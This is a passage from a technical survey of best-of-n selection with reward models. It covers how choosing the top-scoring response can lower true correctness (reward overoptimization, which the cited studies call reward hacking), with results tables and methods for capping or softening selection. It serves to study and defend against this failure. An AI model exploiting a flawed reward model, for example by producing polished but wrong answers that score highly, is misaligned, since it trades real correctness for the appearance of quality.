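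It fails when gold reward can be extremely low. Suppose proxy scores are standard normal, but the harm done by bad responses follows a power law, with P(R < −x) = x⁻³. A disastrous response with an ordinary score then has an enormous positive error. The errors are heavy-tailed, and nothing in the scores reveals it. (If S and R are unrelated, optimization does no harm here. It does harm if the disastrous responses score slightly higher than the others.)

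Sample size is a more practical limit. If a large error occurs once in 100,000 responses, a sample of 16,000 has an 85% chance of containing no example of it.

### How right and wrong answers differ in spread

Yano and colleagues conducted the largest study of how scores relate to correctness. They used an existing dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. They compared the scores of right and wrong answers for six reward models in three settings. Right answers had the higher mean score in all 18 combinations, and wrong answers had the larger score variance in 16. Both exceptions involved Skywork's 4-billion-parameter reward model.

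In 71% of individual cases, right answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers had the larger spread. When scores are normally distributed, this is the condition under which accuracy rises and then falls. The other reported percentages imply that wrong answers had the larger spread in about 80% of cases overall.

Whether such a decline matters in practice depends on when it begins. The table applies their formula for the rough turnover point, n*, to some of the published averages:

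| Reward model | Answers | Gap in mean score | SD, right | SD, wrong | n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO | Llama-3-8B on MATH | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4 |
| RAMO | Llama-3-8B on GSM8K | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 22 |
| Skywork 8B (Qwen) | Llama-3-8B on GSM8K | 3.9 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 125 |
| Skywork 8B (Qwen) | Llama-3-8B on MATH | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 25,000 |
| Skywork 8B (Qwen) | Pythia-12B on MATH | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.5 | over 10³⁰⁰ |

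All five rows meet the condition for a decline, but in the last row the predicted decline begins far too late to matter. The low values for RAMO are consistent with Yano and colleagues' observation that declines were especially common with this reward model.

A larger spread among wrong answers may also come from the reward model's score scale. Suppose the underlying scores are normal with standard deviation 1, and with mean 1.5 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Best-of-n then improves accuracy at every n. Now suppose the reward model outputs −exp(−s/3) instead of the underlying score s. This compresses high scores and stretches low ones. The output scores have a skewness of −1.07 in both groups, and their variance is 2.7 times as large for wrong answers as for right ones.

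For Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, the measured skewness was −0.98 for right answers and −0.77 for wrong ones, and the variance ratio was 2.8. The invented example matches these figures quite well. The turnover formula would predict a peak at n ≈ 70, but accuracy never falls because the order of the responses has not changed. When scores are left-skewed, a difference in variance is therefore weak evidence that accuracy will decline, because the extra spread may lie mostly among low scores.

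Measured accuracy supports this caution. In the results Yano and colleagues tabulate, average accuracy rose between n = 32 and n = 8,192 for the four reward models other than RAMO. With the Skywork 8B model, for example, it rose from 33% to 39% overall, but fell from 16% to 5% in the cases they classified as reward hacking. Accuracy may therefore not decline within a practical number of samples in most of the 71% of cases that meet the condition, but where it does, the loss can be severe.

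### Calibration curves for 65 combinations

The calibration curve avoids this problem because rescaling the scores doesn't change their ranks. Gui and colleagues measured the curve for 13 reward models on five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, instruction following, and programming. Four language models released in 2024 generated the responses, with 32 responses to each of about 500 prompts per task. For each of the 65 pairs of reward model and task, they compared the average correctness of the top-scoring eighth of responses with the overall average.

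The top eighth was worse than average in only six combinations, all on the programming benchmark MBPP+:

| Reward model | Right answer outranks wrong one | Correctness of top eighth, relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 |
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 |

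The second column shows that these reward models were poor judges overall, not only on extreme responses. Four of the six ranked wrong programs above right ones more often than the reverse, and the other two were barely better than chance. The weakest results depend on where the top group begins. One combination on the science questions also turned negative when the group was limited to the top sixteenth, and Eurus became slightly positive when it was widened to the top quarter.

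The method could also detect failures outside programming. A deliberately crude scorer based on response length failed on all five tasks.

Whether a reward model has a bad upper tail depends on the language model whose outputs it scores. The programs that Eurus scored highest were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. Between its peak and n = 32, accuracy fell by 1.1 points for Llama and 17.8 points for Claude. The other five failing reward models also did well on some language models' programs and badly on others'. A sample count that is safe for one language model may therefore be unsafe for another, even with the same reward model and task.

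The high-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were more likely than other wrong programs to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to include a description of it, but 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or assertions.

### Changing what the reward model sees

In the mathematics experiment where removing the question made correctness decline, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Gui and colleagues used two reward models, Tulu-3 8B and Skywork's 4-billion-parameter model, to score the same answers in four formats. The "top 1%" columns show how much more often the highest-scoring answers were correct than the average answer, in percentage points:

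| Input | Tulu ranking accuracy | Tulu top 1% | Skywork ranking accuracy | Skywork top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 | 81% | +8.4 |
| Answer alone | 58% | −3.1 | 80% | +10.1 |
| Placeholder and answer | 70% | +4.9 | 79% | +8.9 |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | +2.3 | 64% | +0.5 |

The decline occurred only when Tulu scored the answer without the question. Skywork performed almost as well without the question, presumably because the written solution contains much of the relevant information. Giving Skywork the wrong question hurt its performance much more than omitting the question.

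The answer-alone format also presented the answer as if the user had written it, which probably contributed to Tulu's failure. On GSM8K, where Gui and colleagues tested four reward models, removing the question did not cause a clear decline.

Tulu failed at moderately high scores as well as extreme ones. With the answer alone, correctness peaked at about n = 3, so the calibration curve turns down near the 75th percentile. With the full input, any turn would be near the 98.6th percentile. A pool of 32 would probably have revealed the first turn but not the second.

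Some of the measured decline may come from the checker. It extracted the final result from each answer, which the model was supposed to put in a box, and counted a correct solution as wrong if it couldn't extract a result. This gold reward therefore measures presentation as well as mathematics. In the failing format, Tulu's top 1% of answers were shorter than the rest and 2.6 points less likely to contain a box. In the other three formats, the top answers were more likely to contain one.

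### How well the common assumptions hold

Reward scores often do not follow a normal distribution overall, but assuming they do may be adequate for forecasting the highest proxy score. The evidence for a normal upper tail covers few prompts, and 5,000 responses contain only about five from the top 0.1%.

If errors were independent of correctness, the scores of right and wrong answers would have the same distribution apart from a shift. The measured variances rule this out for most of the raw scores that Yano and colleagues studied. A change of scale might restore independence in some of these cases, but not on MBPP+, where selection with three of the reward models did worse than random choice. Where the calibration curve keeps rising, independence may still be a useful approximation within the measured ranks.

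Wrong answers usually have more variable scores than right ones, so the assumption of constant error variance fails in the direction that could make gold reward fall. However, left skew makes the variance a poor measure of the upper tail. Comparing how many right and wrong answers exceed a high score is a more direct test.

Responses often have tied reward scores, so the scores are not strictly continuous. In the typical combination studied by Gui and colleagues, 73% of prompts had at least two responses with the same score. But only 7% had a tie at the boundary of the top four responses, and all six failures on MBPP+ remained when the researchers broke ties in 202 different ways. Ties can cause larger errors in the KL formula.

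## Choosing the number of samples when true reward can fall

A developer who can label some responses with gold reward can measure the n beyond which more samples stop helping. Without labels, the developer has to estimate that n from the proxy scores, and the estimate is only as accurate as the assumed relationship between those scores and quality.

### Estimating the whole curve from one pool

A single pool of m scored and labelled responses per prompt is enough to estimate V(n) for every n up to m. The estimate averages the result of best-of-n over every possible set of n responses from the pool, using the weights C(j−1, n−1)/C(m, n) given earlier. It is unbiased because each set is a fair run of best-of-n. Nakano and colleagues used this method in their 2021 paper on WebGPT, a language model that answers questions by browsing the web.

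Suppose a pool contains six answers. In order of increasing proxy score they are wrong, wrong, right, right, right and wrong.

| n | Sets of n answers | Sets in which a right answer wins | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Splitting the pool of six samples into separate pairs would give only three runs of best-of-2, while this method uses all 15 possible pairs. At n = 6 there is only one possible set, so the estimate for each prompt uses a single answer. Estimates for n close to the pool size therefore need many prompts.

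The binomial coefficients become enormous for large pools, but the weights can be computed without them. The top-ranked response has weight n/m, and the weight of rank j−1 is the weight of rank j times (j−n)/(j−1). If several responses have the same score, each gets the average gold reward of the group.

A developer who cares only about large n can also label fewer responses. With a pool of 256 responses and n = 32, the 24 highest-scoring ones carry more than 95% of the weight.

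### Stopping when another sample no longer helps

The pool also gives an estimate of the gain from each additional sample, V(n+1) − V(n). If the calibration curve has a single peak, the shape theorem implies that the best n is the first one at which this gain is zero or negative, as Gui and colleagues point out. If the curve has more than one peak, stopping at that n can be far too early. In the earlier two-hump example, this rule stops at n = 2, where gold reward is 0.37, although best-of-100 reaches 0.87.

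Noise is a more common problem, because the gains are so small. If Q rises steadily from 0 to 1, the twentieth sample adds only 0.0024, and a small sampling error can reverse the sign of the estimate. In the mathematics experiment by Gui and colleagues, every smoothing method gave a best n of 3 or 4 when the Tulu reward model was given only the answer. When Tulu was also given the question, the best n in the pool was 68, but the smoothed estimates ranged from 6 to 45. A poor choice of n would have made little difference in that case, since correctness at the peak of the reported curve was only 0.5 percentage points higher than at n = 256.

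Khalaf and colleagues use HedgeTune to find where the slope of gold reward is zero. It needs gold labels for a one-time calibration, and these could come from a stronger but more expensive judge. For best-of-n, comparing the pool estimates at every n is simpler and rules out choosing a minimum instead of a peak. HedgeTune is more useful for settings that vary continuously, such as the tilt strength λ in soft best-of-n.

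HedgeTune first replaces the scores with ranks. Gold reward under soft best-of-n then stops rising when the covariance between gold reward and rank within a set of candidates, weighted by their selection probabilities, averages zero over many sets. (The paper's theorem instead uses the covariance over all the method's outputs. This cannot be right, because λ has no effect when n = 1, yet that covariance is usually not zero.)

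Khalaf and colleagues tested the three selection methods on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. They trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, with 25% label noise in some runs. Where gold reward rose and then fell, tuning n avoided the decline, and soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the peak. For some proxies, the scores conflicted with the gold reward throughout, and the best λ was zero, which means choosing a candidate at random.

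### Caps tested on other prompts

The n that performs best on a set of prompts does so partly by chance. Gui and colleagues therefore chose a cap on n using half of the prompts, measured its benefit on the other half, then swapped the halves. They kept n = 32 unless the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than average, in which case they picked the best of eight values from 1 to 32.

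Across the 65 combinations of task and reward model, this raised correctness by an average of 0.85 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 1.68. Essentially all of the improvement came from the six MBPP+ combinations with a bad upper tail, where the gain averaged 9.2 points.

For four of the six reward models, the best n was 1, which means not using the reward model to select programs. These four accounted for more than four-fifths of the combined gain, so the procedure helped mainly by identifying reward models that should not be used, and much less by tuning n.

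### Stopping without labels

Proxy scores alone cannot show whether gold reward will fall, so a label-free rule has to assume something about which scores belong to good responses. Yano and colleagues assume that right and wrong answers form two normally distributed clusters of scores, and that the cluster with the higher mean contains the right answers. Their rule works while the system is still sampling:

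1. Fit two normal distributions to the scores drawn so far.
2. Treat the higher cluster as the right answers and the lower one as the wrong answers.
3. If the lower cluster has the larger spread, calculate the rough turnover point n* from the fitted means and spreads.
4. Stop once there are at least 32 answers and n* is no larger than the number drawn, and return the answer with the highest score.

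If the higher cluster contains the wrong answers, the result depends on the spreads. When wrong answers also vary more, the lower cluster is the narrower one, so the rule never stops early and accuracy falls as n grows, as it would under ordinary best-of-n. When right answers vary more, the rule stops early and may miss a recovery in accuracy at larger n, where right answers would have received most of the highest scores.

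Wrong answers had the higher mean in 11% of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined. Only 1.4% of the cases were harmful, meaning that right answers also had the larger spread. Requiring the means to differ by at least one point would reduce the harmful share to 0.4%, but it would also reduce the share of cases in which the rule could help from 71% to 57%.

These percentages come from labelled answers, so they don't show how often the fitted clusters correspond to right and wrong answers. The clusters could instead reflect two ways of solving the problem. Left skew is also common, and it can make a single group of scores look like a narrow high cluster and a broad low one. This can make the rule stop even when accuracy is still rising.

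The table shows accuracy with a planned budget of 8,192 answers. "Declining cases" are those that Yano and colleagues classified as reward hacking:

| Reward model | All cases, full budget | All cases, early stopping | Declining cases, full budget | Declining cases, early stopping | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
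| Skywork 8B (Qwen) | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Ai2) | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

Early stopping prevented only part of the decline. With the Skywork 8B model, accuracy in the declining cases was 15.7% at n = 32, so early stopping recovered about a third of the accuracy lost to additional samples. With a planned budget of 1,024, it lowered overall accuracy for all four reward models, by at most 0.4 points. Its more dependable benefit is saving computation.

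### What a safe n depends on

The largest safe n depends on the reward model's error and on *coverage*, which is how readily the reference policy produces good responses. Suppose S and R both lie between 0 and 1, and let τ be the reward model's root-mean-square error over reference responses. To see how error and coverage interact, we can compare best-of-n with a better policy that makes no response more than M times as likely as the reference policy does. For example, if 5% of reference responses are good, a policy that returns only those, in their original proportions, has M = 20.

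With too few samples, best-of-n may not find a response as good as the better policy's. Accepting each reference response with a suitable probability, which averages 1/M, produces draws from the better policy. The chance of accepting none of n responses is at most exp(−n/M). If at least one is accepted, the winner's proxy score is at least as high as that of a draw from the better policy.

With too many samples, errors take over. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error of its selections is at most nτ², and it overrates them by at most τ√n on average. The same argument gives τ√M for the better policy. Adding the three terms gives

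shortfall in average R ≤ exp(−n/M) + τ√M + τ√n

For M = 20 and τ = 0.01, the bound is 0.68 at n = 10, 0.15 at n = 90 and 0.36 at n = 1,000. It describes the worst case, in which the errors are concentrated among the top 1/n of responses. To choose n using the bound, a developer would need to estimate τ and M, and estimating τ requires gold labels.

In 2025, Huang and colleagues found that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal in this setting for right-or-wrong rewards, as *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* recounts. For graded rewards, a fixed limit M is unrealistic because a better policy can make some long responses vastly more likely. A weaker measure of coverage is C, the average ratio of a policy's probability to the reference probability over the policy's own responses. If only C is limited, best-of-n is no longer optimal, even with the best n.

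Their alternative is a *pessimistic* rule that maximizes

average S − βC/2

where β sets the size of the penalty. The reason for this penalty is that a policy overrates its own responses by at most τ√C on average, which is never more than βC/2 + τ²/(2β). Maximizing the objective therefore maximizes a guaranteed minimum for gold reward. If the better policy has coverage C* and β = τ/√C*, the shortfall is at most 2τ√C*, or 0.09 in the example above. This bound doesn't contain n, so additional samples only help to approximate the chosen policy. In practice, the advantage largely disappeared: well-tuned best-of-n mostly gave better results than the pessimistic rule in Huang and colleagues' experiments, or needed fewer samples.

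### Choosing n for win rate

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* attributes this gap partly to the choice of measure. It replaces average gold reward with win rate, and τ with q, the share of pairs of reference responses that S and R rank differently. (A tie in only one of the two rewards counts as half.) Rescaling the proxy scores changes τ but not q. Well-tuned best-of-n is optimal for win rate only if q is small.

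A simple bound shows why n still needs tuning. Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n+1) on the proxy, and it makes no response more than n times as likely, so its win rate by gold reward is at least

n/(n+1) − nq

The lower bound on the win rate is highest near n = 1/√q − 1, where it equals (1 − √q)². If the reward model misorders 1% of pairs (q = 0.01), the bound guarantees a win rate of at least 81% at n = 9. It can guarantee a win rate above 50% only if q is below 8.6%.

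A large n can be unsafe even when the reward model orders almost all pairs of responses correctly. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to the worst 0.5% of responses and ranks the rest perfectly. It misorders about 1% of pairs, but best-of-139 returns one of those responses half the time.

The paper's variant that prevents reward hacking penalizes a policy for the probability it places on responses beyond M times their reference probability. With well-tuned regularization, the variant's win rate is also optimal. If the penalty were replaced by a hard limit, the solution would be to choose at random from the top 1/M of responses, no matter how many are drawn. The paper also proves that Huang and colleagues' pessimistic rule can have an arbitrarily worse win-rate shortfall than this variant.

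### Softening the selection

Soft best-of-n with a fixed λ approaches the tilted policy as n grows, so adding samples cannot increase optimization of the proxy indefinitely. The developer then has to choose λ instead of n, which requires the same knowledge of gold reward.

Khalaf and colleagues ran a synthetic test in which gold reward fell across the top 5% of proxy scores. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n at the same n. A developer could also have used ordinary best-of-n with a smaller n.

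Gui and colleagues made that comparison, with a version of soft best-of-n that uses ranks instead of scores. Both methods were tuned on one half of the prompts and tested on the other:

| Gain in correctness over best-of-32 | Cap on n | Soft selection by rank |
|---|---|---|
| All 65 combinations | 0.85 points | 0.68 points |
| The six with a bad upper tail | 9.24 points | 9.16 points |

The similar results are unsurprising, since tilting by rank gives almost the same policy as best-of-n with a suitable n. Judging from the averages, soft selection lost about 0.2 points per combination on the other 59, where the cap had no net effect. The difference over all 65 combinations was not statistically clear. A cap also uses less compute, because soft selection draws all 32 responses even when their scores have little effect on which one is chosen.

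### Adapting the selection rule to each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between soft and pessimistic selection separately for each prompt, without gold labels. They scale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and estimate κ, which measures how strongly scores crowd towards the maximum, by applying the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − S). (They call a large κ a heavy tail, but bounded scores cannot be heavy-tailed in the usual sense.) They then set

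α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is the median κ over all prompts, and select a response with probability proportional to

(1 + (α−1)λS)^(1/(α−1))

When α is close to 1, this is soft best-of-n. At α = 2, the weight is linear in the score. The two are very different when λ is large. At λ = 100, soft best-of-n is e⁵⁰ times as likely to select a response that scores 1 as one that scores 0.5. The factor is 3.8 at α = 1.5, the value for a prompt with the median κ, and 2.0 at α = 2.

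Instead of using labels, the method assumes that prompts with many near-maximum scores need more caution. The supporting theory takes the size of the reward model's errors as given and doesn't show that errors are larger on these prompts. If good and bad responses swapped scores, κ could stay the same, in which case the selection rule wouldn't change either.

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and open-ended instructions, with n up to 1,024. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically overoptimized, while gold reward under the pessimistic rule levelled off early. Best-of-Tails usually reached a higher gold reward than the pessimistic rule without a later decline, though in some combinations it only matched one of the other methods. Hsu and colleagues warn that estimates of κ can be unreliable with fewer than 50 samples or when the scores form several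 clusters.

As the paper writes it, the pessimistic rule in this comparison also favors high-scoring responses less strongly than the exact solution under the penalty on C. That solution weights each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, which rises as the penalty weakens. The paper's formula has no threshold, so a response that scores 1 never gets more than twice the weight of one that scores 0.5. This may explain why the rule levelled off so early.

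### Testing a larger n

Because of the invisible-tail bound, we cannot use a labelled pool to certify a sample count n larger than the pool. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the pool size and recommend keeping n near the measured peak or near the point where the curve levels off.

A developer can test a larger n directly by drawing that many samples per prompt. Testing n = 1,000 on 300 prompts requires generating and scoring 300,000 responses, but only the top-scoring response to each prompt needs a gold label. The standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 2.9 percentage points, and a decline smaller than that could go unnoticed. The developer would also have to repeat the test after changing the language model, the reward model or the task.
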